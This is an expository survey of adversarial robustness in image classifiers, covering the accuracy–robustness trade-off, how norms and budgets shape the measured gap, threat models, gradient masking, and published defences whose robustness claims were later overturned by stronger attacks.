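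Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, find the fault in the loss that adversarial training minimises. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 90% for a photograph and 60% for a permitted alteration of it. "Cat" is the best answer for both. Yet the usual training target is 90% for both, so a model that gave the true probabilities would incur a penalty. To reduce the penalty, training flattens the model's probabilities around each image, which can cost accuracy. Write p(y|x) for the true probabilities and q(y|x) for the model's. The two training errors are then

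usual error = E( max over x′ within ε of x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x′) ) )

SCORE = E( max over x′ within ε of x of KL( p(y|x′) ‖ q(y|x′) ) )

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. SCORE (self-consistent robust error) compares the model's probabilities with the true ones at the altered image, so a model that gives the true probabilities has zero error. Pang and colleagues still assume that the best label does not change within the budget, so the test stays the same.

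Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so SCORE cannot be minimised directly → developers need a substitute.

Pang and colleagues prove that, if a true distance replaces KL, SCORE exceeds the usual error by at most a constant C. C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering the usual error therefore helps at first, but pushing it below C makes the model too smooth and can raise SCORE again. In practice, they kept the usual training procedure and replaced KL with the squared distance between the probabilities.

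The new loss modestly improved both clean and robust accuracy. With the WideResNet-28-10 architecture and a million generated training images, an earlier recipe reached 85.97% clean accuracy and 60.73% accuracy under AutoAttack. The new loss reached 88.61% and 61.04% with half as many passes through the training data. Bunzel lists 96.0% clean accuracy for a standard model of this architecture, so the new loss recovered about a quarter of the ten points the earlier recipe had lost. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off remains in practice and attribute it to limited training data.

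### The distance between classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) keeps the usual definition and argues that image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. The paper compares every CIFAR-10 training image with every training image of a different class. The closest pair had an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212, or 54 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8 steps cannot cover half of either distance.

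If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than r. Such a change leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the answer stays the same. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the largest change usually allowed in an attack.

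Applying the rule requires knowing where every possible image of each class lies, but Yang and colleagues measured only the images in the dataset. They acknowledge that their result does not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on new images. This limitation is serious because a sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same separation test, even though no classifier for that task is both accurate and robust. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is fifty times the attacker's budget of 0.06. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that the task's underlying distribution is not separated, but a finite sample would not show this.

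In their training experiments, an adversarially trained network correctly labelled 99.84% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 training images, and about 93% of them under a ten-step attack. On the test images, these figures fell to 83.51% and 43.51%. The network could combine accuracy and robustness on images it had trained on, but much of the robustness did not carry over to new ones. Its clean accuracy also fell by about 16 points between training and test images, compared with only about six for a standard network.

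Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network relies less on particular details. With Zhang and colleagues' training method at its strongest setting, dropout raised accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. With ordinary adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.69 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 0.44 points. These results support the view that poor generalisation causes part of the loss, though most of it remained.

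Even if a robust classifier exists, a training program may be unable to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this point with a family of artificial tasks. Each task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a learning program can easily find one with 100% clean accuracy. The paper argues that these facts don't imply that a program can learn the robust classifier. Similarly, the nearest-class rule proves that a good classifier exists but doesn't give a way to learn it from 50,000 images.

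### Combining a standard model with a robust one

Another approach is to accept that the two kinds of model have different strengths and use both. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the probabilities of a standard model and a robust one:

mixed probability = (1 − α) × standard model's probability + α × robust model's probability

The weight α is at least one half. The method relies on the robust model being much more confident in its correct answers, even on attacked images, than in its wrong answers, even on unaltered images. Bai and colleagues convert the standard model's output to 100% for its highest-scoring class and 0% for the rest, so that the standard model always has the same influence.

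Suppose the robust model's weight in the mixture, α, is 0.6. On an attacked image, the robust model gives the correct class 85% and a wrong class 10%, while the standard model gives the wrong class 100%. The mixture is still right, because the correct class gets 0.6 × 85%, or 51%, and the wrong class gets 40% + 0.6 × 10%, or 46%. On an unaltered image, the robust model may give a wrong class 55% and the correct class 25%. If the standard model gives the correct class 100%, the mixture corrects the mistake, with 55% for the correct class and 33% for the wrong one. In general, the standard model cannot overturn the robust model's answer if the robust model's top class leads every other class by more than (1 − α)/α, which is two-thirds here.

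MixedNUTS then adjusts the robust model's scores to widen large leads and shrink small ones. A search over 512 combinations sets the adjustment's three parameters together with α, without retraining either network. On CIFAR-100, the mixture gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the best single robust model and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS reached 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. Its robust error of 30.3% is almost the same as in the running example, but its clean error of 4.8% is nearly five times as high. Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with the smallest loss of clean accuracy in the main CIFAR-10 track, 4.27 points, but that figure matches an earlier mixed model with 95.23% clean accuracy. MixedNUTS lost 4.31 points.

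The mixture reduces the loss of clean accuracy, but it has to run two networks for every image and gets nearly all its robustness from one of them. It therefore doesn't show that a single network can learn to be both accurate on clean images and robust to attack.

### Recent attempts to narrow the trade-off

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents an addition to existing networks that improves accuracy under several attacks, including AutoAttack, but still reports a modest fall in clean accuracy. The paper describes this fall as a common trade-off in adversarial training.

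*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one network on attacks of different sizes, including no attack. A setting controls how often the network trains on unaltered images. The table compares the result with other WideResNet-28-10 models on CIFAR-10. The comparison is loose because the training data differ. The models in the two middle rows used a million generated images.

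| Training of WideResNet-28-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, as listed by Bunzel | 96.0% | close to 0% |
| Earlier robust recipe, as listed by Pang and colleagues | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| Squared distance, Pang and colleagues | 88.61% | 61.04% |
| *Towards One-for-All Robustness* | 94.19% | 48.27% |

The 2026 network comes within two points of the standard model's clean accuracy, but its accuracy under attack is almost 13 points lower than that of the model by Pang and colleagues. Showing it unaltered images more often raised its clean accuracy by another 0.37 points and lowered its accuracy under attack by 1.64 points. The same change improved both figures for ResNet-18, a smaller network, so the trade-off varies even within one method.

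*Robust Alignment* (2026) reports the best average of clean and robust accuracy among ten methods on CIFAR-100. That average weights the two equally, which suits a user who expects attacks on half of all inputs. It can rise while robust accuracy falls, so a better average does not by itself mean that a method has overcome the trade-off.

The two middle rows are better evidence that some of the loss is avoidable, because clean accuracy rose by 2.64 points between them with no fall in robust accuracy. Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss on CIFAR-10 is avoidable. Applying the bound of Tsipras and colleagues would require an estimate of how well features that survive the attack predict the labels of photographs, and the distances that Yang and colleagues measured can't be used to make that estimate. The theorems of Suggala and colleagues depend on a margin that nobody has established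 for all the images a model might be given.

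## How the permitted changes set the size of the gap

Nearly every robust accuracy quoted so far is for one attack budget, 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. Under other limits on the attacker, the same model's robust error can be close to its clean error or as high as 100%.

### The distance to the nearest error

For each image there is a smallest change that makes the model err. Write d(x) for the size of that change:

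d(x) = min of ‖δ‖ over all δ with f(x + δ) ≠ y

If the model already mislabels the unaltered image, d(x) is zero. An attacker with budget ε succeeds on an image exactly when d(x) is no larger than ε, so

robust accuracy at ε = share of images with d(x) > ε

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests on this formula and plots robust accuracy as a curve that starts at clean accuracy and falls as ε grows. A leaderboard score is the point on this curve at one value of ε.

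The table gives invented distances for the 10,000 images in the running example. A step is 1/255, the smallest possible change to a pixel value.

| Budget in steps | Images that first fail at this budget | All images that fail | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 500 | 600 | 6% |
| 4 | 700 | 1,300 | 13% |
| 8 | 1,700 | 3,000 | 30% |
| 16 | 3,500 | 6,500 | 65% |
| 32 | 3,100 | 9,600 | 96% |
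| 64 | 400 | 10,000 | 100% |

A tester who chose 4 steps would report a gap of 12 points for this model, and one who chose 16 would report 64 points.

Every model fails at a large enough budget. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 128 steps can turn every photograph into the same grey square. The model gives that square a single label, which is correct for at most 1,000 of the 10,000 images, so its robust error is at least 90%. We learn nothing about the model from these errors, because a grey square shows no object.

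Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, summarise the whole curve by the size of change that halves a model's accuracy. They tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured each change by its root mean square over all pixel values, in steps. The curves of the models they tested were close to exponential:

accuracy at size D ≈ clean accuracy × 2^(−D/H)

where H is the halving size. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 80.5% and a halving size of 0.15 steps. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of only 60.8%, but its halving size was 2.56 steps, 17 times as large. By the formula, the two curves cross at about 0.065 steps, which an attacker reaches by changing roughly one value in 240 by a single step. The ordinary network is the more accurate of the two only against attackers weaker than that.

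### Models that change places as the budget grows

The ranking of two defended models can also depend on how large a change is permitted. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained by the methods of Madry and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. Madry's network had the higher clean accuracy, 87.3% against 84.9%, but under a repeated-step attack at 8/255, Zhang's led by 56.8% to 48.3%. Zhang's was still ahead when the limit was 0.05 (about 13/255), but Madry's was ahead again at 0.15 (about 38/255).

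The first crossing matters more in practice. It lies between no attack and the usual budget, and it reflects the clean accuracy that Zhang's network gives up. The second may lie at budgets where the labels cannot be trusted, because a user study cited by Suggala and colleagues cast doubt on them at a budget of 0.1.

Scionis and colleagues looked for such changes of order by ranking 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, at ten budgets. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places across these budgets, and under the ℓ∞ norm all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. But a small difference in accuracy can change a model's rank. The two best CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 kept 67.9% and 67.8% accuracy on 1,000 images, a difference of one image.

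To avoid choosing a single budget, Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. An image whose nearest error is at distance d counts as correct at every budget below d, so the area equals the average distance to the nearest error. They divide each model's area by that of a hypothetical model whose distance on every image is the largest among the compared models. One network ranked third at 8/255, with 66.7% robust accuracy, but first on this index, with 87.7%. The leader at 8/255 scored 83.8% on the index, so the third-ranked network must be more accurate than the leader at some other budget.

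The index implicitly gives equal weight to every budget up to the one at which the imaginary model fails on its last image, even if some of those budgets allow changes that alter an image's correct label. It also depends on which models are compared. A user who knows roughly how much an attacker can change would do better to read the curve at that budget, and Scionis and colleagues likewise advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

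### Three norms on one photograph

A budget consists of a number and a norm, and the same number permits very different changes under different norms. Besides ℓ∞ and ℓ2, Scionis and colleagues use the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, their budgets permit the following changes.

| Budget | Largest change to a single value | Change to each value if spread evenly |
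|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 127.5 steps | 2.3 steps |
| ℓ1, 12 | 255 steps | 1.0 step |

An attacker who shifts every value by the full 8 steps makes a change with an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Under the ℓ2 budget, the attacker could shift only 254 of the 3,072 values by 8 steps, but could also change one value from 0.3 to 0.8, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Neither set of changes contains the other, so 0.5 and 8/255 alone don't show which attacker is stronger.

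A model's robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is at least its accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 and at most its accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. This is because every change within the ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, and every change with an ℓ2 length of at most 8/255 is within the ℓ∞ budget. For ℓ2 budgets between those two, including the usual 0.5, the model has to be tested to find out whether its ℓ2 or ℓ∞ accuracy is higher.

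Tests by Scionis and colleagues show that the order depends on how the model was trained. The next table gives accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under their largest set of attacks. The ℓ0 norm in the last row is the number of places where the image changes.

| Norm used in training | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| ℓ2 (ResNet-18) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
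| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| ℓ0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The first two rows are the fairest to compare, because both networks have the same architecture and come from the same research group. Training against ℓ2 changes instead of ℓ∞ changes lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 13.4 points but raised ℓ1 accuracy by 39.2 points. A probable reason for the ℓ1 gain is that an ℓ1 attacker can replace twelve values completely, while a network trained at ℓ∞ 8/255 has been trained only on changes about a thirtieth of that size. In an extreme case, the network trained on ℓ0 attacks ranks first of the 20 against ℓ0 attacks but has 0% accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255.

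Dong and colleagues concluded that adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes also protects against ℓ2 changes. The 65.3% accuracy under ℓ2 in the first row is consistent with this, but accuracy under ℓ1 is 4.4%, so the protection need not extend to ℓ1.

If an attacker can choose any of the three norms for each image, the model has to withstand all three, so its accuracy is at most the lowest figure in its row. This upper bound is highest in the table for the ℓ2-trained network, at 43.6%, compared with 36.0% for the network trained on three norms together. The difference is weak evidence against training on several norms, because the networks also differ in age, architecture and training data. It does show that including a norm in training does not guarantee a good score under it.

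### Why MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ

The same budget can also be mild on one dataset and severe on another. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) compares MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with CIFAR-10. The best clean accuracies on the two datasets were less than three points apart. After adversarial training, however, a network kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, but 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a budget about a tenth as large.

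Part of the explanation is that most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white. Suppose every value is exactly 0 or 1 and the attacker can change each by at most 0.3. A 0 then stays at or below 0.3, and a 1 stays at or above 0.7. A program that rounds each value before classifying recovers the original picture exactly, so its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy. Photographs have many values in between, which rounding would not restore.

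Ding and colleagues tested this by pushing the CIFAR-10 values towards 0 and 1 by degrees. For each pixel value x and a saturation level p, they computed

new value = ½ + ½ × sign(2x − 1) × |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 nothing changes. At p = 8, values of 0.4 and 0.6 become about 0.17 and 0.83, and at p = ∞ every value except ½ becomes 0 or 1. They trained new networks at each value of p and attacked the saturated images at 8/255.

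| Saturation level | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (values closer to ½) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original images) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

The standard network lost only 2.1 points of clean accuracy between the original images and level 16, so the pictures remained about as easy to recognise. Yet the adversarially trained network's boundary error fell from 42.2 points to 0.5. By contrast, blurring the MNIST digits reduced robust accuracy from 95.1% to 83.1% at the strongest blur, while the clean accuracy of standard training stayed near 99%.

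Saturation would not work as a defence for ordinary photographs. Ding and colleagues' attacker alters the image after saturation, but a real attacker would alter the photograph beforehand. A small change could then move a pixel value from just below ½ to just above it, and saturation would enlarge that change.

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to such differences because it depends only on whether the classes can be told apart, while robust accuracy also depends on how far apart they are. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with two labelling rules for inputs made of 3,072 independent values, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If the label depends on whether the first value exceeds ½, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can succeed only on the 6.3% of inputs where that value is within 8/255 of ½. If the label depends on whether the sum exceeds 1,536, the attacker can move the sum by 96 by shifting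 every value in the same direction. The sum has a standard deviation of only 16, so the attacker can push it across the threshold for practically every input. A perfect classifier has no clean error under either rule, but its robust error is 6.3% under the first and almost 100% under the second.

For real images, Ding and colleagues could not find a complete explanation. They tested whether values at 0 or 1 leave the attacker less room because they can move in only one direction. Letting the attacker go outside the range from 0 to 1 hardly changed accuracy, which went from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original CIFAR-10 images and stayed at 78.1% at saturation level 8. They also considered whether saturation moves the classes further apart. This fits the general trend, but three versions of MNIST with the same average distance between classes still differed in the share of predictions that withstood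 the attack: 91.3% for blurred digits, 94.6% for the originals with reduced contrast, and 98.6% for black-and-white digits with reduced contrast.

A dataset that is harder to classify without an attack can be easier to classify under one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, standard training reached 92.7% clean accuracy on the pictures and 88.3% on outlines drawn from them by an edge detector. Under attack, adversarially trained networks kept 65.3% accuracy on the pictures and 86.6% on the outlines. A robust error of 30% therefore doesn't mean the same thing on every dataset, even when the clean error and the attack budget are the same.

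### What the attacker knows

The formula for robust error takes the worst permitted change, whoever finds it. An attacker who knows less about the model may fail to find that change, so tests with less-informed attackers usually give higher accuracies. Dong and colleagues distinguish four levels of knowledge:

- A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including any defence.
- A transfer attacker has the training data, trains a substitute model and attacks that, in the hope that the same altered images will fool the target.
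- A score-based attacker can submit images and see the probability that the target gives each class.
- A decision-based attacker can submit images and sees only the chosen class.

The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at ℓ∞ 8/255. NES and NATTACK are score-based attacks, limited here to 20,000 queries per image. The noisy network adds random noise to its own computation.

| Network | Clean | White-box | Transfer | NES | NATTACK |
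|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained (Madry's method) | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| Noisy | 86.1% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 48.6% |

The undefended network has an error of 29.7% under the transfer attack, almost the same as in the running example, but 100% under a white-box attack. Unless a report states what the attacker knows, a robust error of 30% could describe a network near the top of the leaderboard or one with no defence. Dong and colleagues used Zhang's defended network as the substitute to attack the three in the table, and a different substitute could have changed the transfer figures.

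The noisy network shows that a high score against a poorly informed attacker can depend on the attack. It has the best score in the table against NES, which estimates how the output responds to small changes, but these estimates are unreliable when the output is random. NATTACK, which has the same access, lowers the network's score from 79.7% to 48.6%.

A developer who keeps the model secret has some reason to report the higher figures. Maho and colleagues found that an attacker who sees only the class the model chooses needed changes about 20 times as large, on average, as a white-box attacker to halve a model's accuracy. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the factor was only about four. But a secret model can leak, and only the white-box score does not depend on secrecy.

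### Five kinds of attacker

A norm and a budget are convenient for testing, but real attackers have other limits. Gilmer and colleagues sort these limits into five action spaces. An action space is the set of inputs an attacker may choose from.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with a change that no person could detect | None found in a real system |
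| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input that looks genuine to a person | A banned visitor's disguise that deceives a face-recognition camera without alerting the guards |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that delivers a certain content or function | Spam that still advertises the product, or malware that still runs |
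| Unconstrained input | Any input at all | Whatever a thief can hold up to a stolen phone to unlock it |

In the boxing example, the pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will accept any change that leaves the match watchable. The guards in the face-recognition example would notice a mask, but they do not know the visitor's real face, so the disguise does not have to resemble it. The attacker starts from a given input only in the first two action spaces. The spammer, for example, writes a message from scratch, so there is no original to measure a change against.

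The changes allowed in the standard CIFAR-10 test are closest to indistinguishable perturbations. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service where an attacker would be limited to such changes, and found none. A less visible change would often help the attacker, for example by delaying discovery, but an attacker who could not make an invisible change would make a visible one.

They also examined the examples that earlier papers had used to justify small changes. One was an altered stop sign that deceives a self-driving car. An attacker who wants a crash can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Another was a number plate altered so that a traffic camera misreads it. People can review the photographs, and a driver who is wrongly fined can contest it, so the attacker would do better to use a clear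 spray that overexposes the plate in the photograph.

Even for invisible changes, a norm is a poor measure of what people can see. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values by a large amount, but few people would notice. A budget large enough to allow that shift would also allow changes that anyone could see. Even two changes of equal ℓ2 length can differ greatly in visibility.

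Gilmer and colleagues tried a content-preserving attack on the best-known MNIST defence, by Madry and colleagues, which nobody had broken at its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They changed only the background, meaning pixels more than two places away from the bright strokes of the digit. A person could still read the digit, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line at a random angle across the image, typically found an error within six tries without any knowledge of the network.

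### The case for a small, precise test

Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy originally intended small norms as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. Nobody has to look at the altered images when the norm is small, whereas someone would have to check whether a pirated film is still watchable. Goodfellow, also a co-author of Gilmer's, adds in a footnote that work on small changes can be useful basic research if it reveals something fundamental about deep networks.

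The test is also useful because it gives a lower bound on robust error against a less restricted attacker. A small change that preserves the label also preserves the content, so an attacker who may make any content-preserving change can make all the small changes and many others. If this attacker starts from the same images and knows the same things about the model as one limited to small changes, robust error cannot be lower. For example, a copyright filter that misses 30% of films under changes of at most 8/255 will miss at least 30% when the pirate can also crop them.

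This argument applies only to attackers who can set pixel values exactly. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign cannot control each value that the car's camera records, so they cannot make many of the changes that the ℓ∞ budget allows. The robust error at 8/255 might overestimate or underestimate the error such an attacker can cause.

A good score under a small norm does not imply a good score against a wider set of changes, as the background attack on MNIST showed. An improvement under one norm also may not carry over to another. Gilmer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the best solutions to the toy problem mostly relied on training directly for its score and did not seem to generalise to other threat models. Later results from Scionis and colleagues support this, since the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 beats its ℓ2-trained counterpart by 13 points under ℓ∞ but loses by 39 under ℓ1.

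The reply therefore justifies rejecting models that fail the small test, but the criticism is right that passing it does not make a system secure. Gilmer and colleagues' failure to find a real case is weaker evidence than their experiment, because it shows only that five researchers could not think of one in 2018, and they allowed that one might still turn up. Even a convincing case would not change the result of the experiment, in which an MNIST defence that nobody had broken at its budget of 0.3 got nothing right once the attacker could change the background freely.

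## Why measured robust accuracy can be too high

Once a tester has chosen the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows, a model has a single true robust accuracy on a given set of images. Attacks can only set an upper limit on it, because failing to find a harmful change does not prove that none exists. The better the attack searches, the closer the measured value is to the true one.

### How an attack can miss an error

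The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-by-step search that adversarial training also uses. It raises the model's loss in small steps until no small step raises it further, but there may be a higher loss elsewhere.

Running an attack for more steps doesn't necessarily make it stronger. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few steps. So the fact that an attack ran for 1,000 steps is poor evidence that it was strong.

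The attack can also find the permitted change with the highest loss and still miss one that causes an error. The usual loss for an image is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Suppose the correct class is "cat", and one permitted change lowers its probability to 40% and gives "dog" and "deer" 30% each. The loss is 0.92, but the model still answers "cat". Another change gives "cat" 45% and "dog" 50%, so the model answers wrongly, but the loss is 0.80. An attack that maximises the loss would choose the first change and miss the error.

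In *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) found that, in an adversarially trained network, the failed attacks that had raised the loss most had scattered the probability over several classes. They then attacked five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 22 different losses, 20 of which targeted a particular class. Compared with using only the usual loss, this lowered measured robust accuracy under the same ℓ∞ budget by five to six points, from about 62% to 56–58%.

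### Certified, true and measured accuracy

A lower bound on robust accuracy comes from certification, which proves for a particular image that no permitted change can alter the model's correct answer. Certified accuracy is the share of images with such a proof. For the same model, images and budget,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

Suppose a model has a certified accuracy of 40% and a measured robust accuracy of 70% on 10,000 images. The proofs cover 4,000 images, and the model errs on 3,000 others, either before or after an attack. For the remaining 3,000, the tester has found neither a proof nor a change that makes the model err. True robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 70%, and these figures give no reason to favor the midpoint of 55%. With a clean error of 1%, as in the running example, the boundary error is between 29 and 59 points,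 and the ratio of robust to clean error is between 30 and 60.

Such a wide range also makes it hard to rank models. A model with 45% certified and 65% measured accuracy could be better or worse than this one. We could be sure it was at least as good only if its certified accuracy were 70% or more.

The bounds can also be close together. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that had been trained to make proofs possible. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its measured accuracy was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a 0.64-point range. The network's developers had reported 96.38% from their own attacks, which was at least 2.4 points too high.

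A proof applies only to the image it was made for. Carlini and colleagues point out that it guarantees nothing about images outside the test set, which are the ones that matter in use. Certified accuracy therefore has sampling error, just as clean accuracy does.

### Gradient masking

A defence can stop an attack from finding errors without removing them. PGD uses the gradient, the slope of the loss, to choose its direction. If a defence makes the slope flat, wrong or erratic, PGD fails even though changes that cause errors remain within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking.

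Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can cause it:

- The model contains a sudden jump or a numerical fault, so the slope is missing or wrong.
- The model uses fresh randomness each time, so the slope at one moment is a poor guide to the next.
- The model repeats a computation many times, so the slope shrinks almost to zero or grows out of control.

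Thermometer encoding, a defence for CIFAR-10, introduces sudden jumps by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the slope is zero. The developers reported 50% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.031, and 80% when they added adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues got round the encoding by running the model unchanged to get its answers but replacing each jump in the encoding with a gentle ramp when they calculated the slope. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0% without adversarial training, and from 80% to 30% with it. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the trained network weaker. Its developers had trained it against a weak attack, and it did not withstand a stronger one.

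Another defence randomly resized each ImageNet picture and placed it at a random position within a border. Its developers measured 32.8% accuracy under attack on images that the model had originally classified correctly. They considered it computationally impossible for an attack to account for many more of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the slope over random choices at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

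Masking can also arise by accident. Suppose a network's scores for three classes are 300, 100 and 50. The first score converts to a probability so close to 100% that a computer typically rounds the loss and its slope to zero. Dividing all the scores by 100 would not change the network's answers, but would lower the top probability to 82% and restore a usable slope. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. An attack using the usual loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while a wider set of attacks lowered it to 40.22%.

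They therefore proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

DLR loss = −(correct class's score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

DLR stands for difference of logits ratio, where logits are the scores. In the example, the loss is −200/250, or −0.8. Dividing the scores by 100 makes it −2/2.5, which is also −0.8. The loss is positive only when the model gives a wrong answer.

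### Warning signs

A white-box attacker can do everything that a less informed attacker can, so it should lower accuracy at least as much. If the less informed attacker lowers accuracy further, the white-box search has failed. This happened in the test of thermometer encoding, before anyone overturned the claim that it was robust. Images prepared against a different network lowered the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack lowered it only to 80%.

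Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues list several other checks:

- An attack with many steps should do more damage than an attack with one step.
- Doubling the number of steps should not reveal many new errors. If it does, the attack stopped too early.
- A larger budget should produce more errors, and with no limit on the change, accuracy should fall at least to the level of guessing.
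- Random changes within the budget should not find errors that a directed search has missed.

Carlini and colleagues advise making these comparisons for each image as well as for the total, since two attacks with equal totals may succeed on different images.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can pass every check and still be worthless. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the loss and the direction of the slope at each of PGD's 20 steps, using 3,000 Fashion-MNIST images per model. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar records. The study used a single small network design, so its evidence is limited, but it is a reason not to take a well-behaved slope as proof of robustness.

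### Overturned claims

Researchers have repeatedly retested published defences with stronger attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine uncertified defences at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The attacks did not reduce the robustness claimed for the other two, both forms of adversarial training.

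Croce and Hein then tested 49 models from recent papers with the same set of attacks. Measured accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one model. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The exception differed from its published figure by only 0.03 points, and its developers had used an attack that required far more computation.

The table compares some of the published claims for CIFAR-10 with later measurements, all at a budget of 8/255 or 0.031. PixelDefend uses an image-generating model to clean up each picture before classifying it. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes its slope useless to an attacker.

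| Defence | Published robust accuracy | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Highest claim at 8/255 in Croce and Hein's comparison | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 7.4% |
| Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.0% |

At its claimed robust accuracy of 68.7%, the network would have had 31.3% error under attack, close to the 30% in the running example. Its robust error was actually at least 63.5%. It was less robust than the older network by Madry and colleagues, although its published robust accuracy was more than 20 points higher.

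The errors in published scores varied widely. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, 16 had their robust accuracy change by less than six points, and the other nine lost between 11 and 40. Subtracting a fixed amount from every published score, say five points, would be roughly right for most of these models but would leave the scores of those nine much too high.

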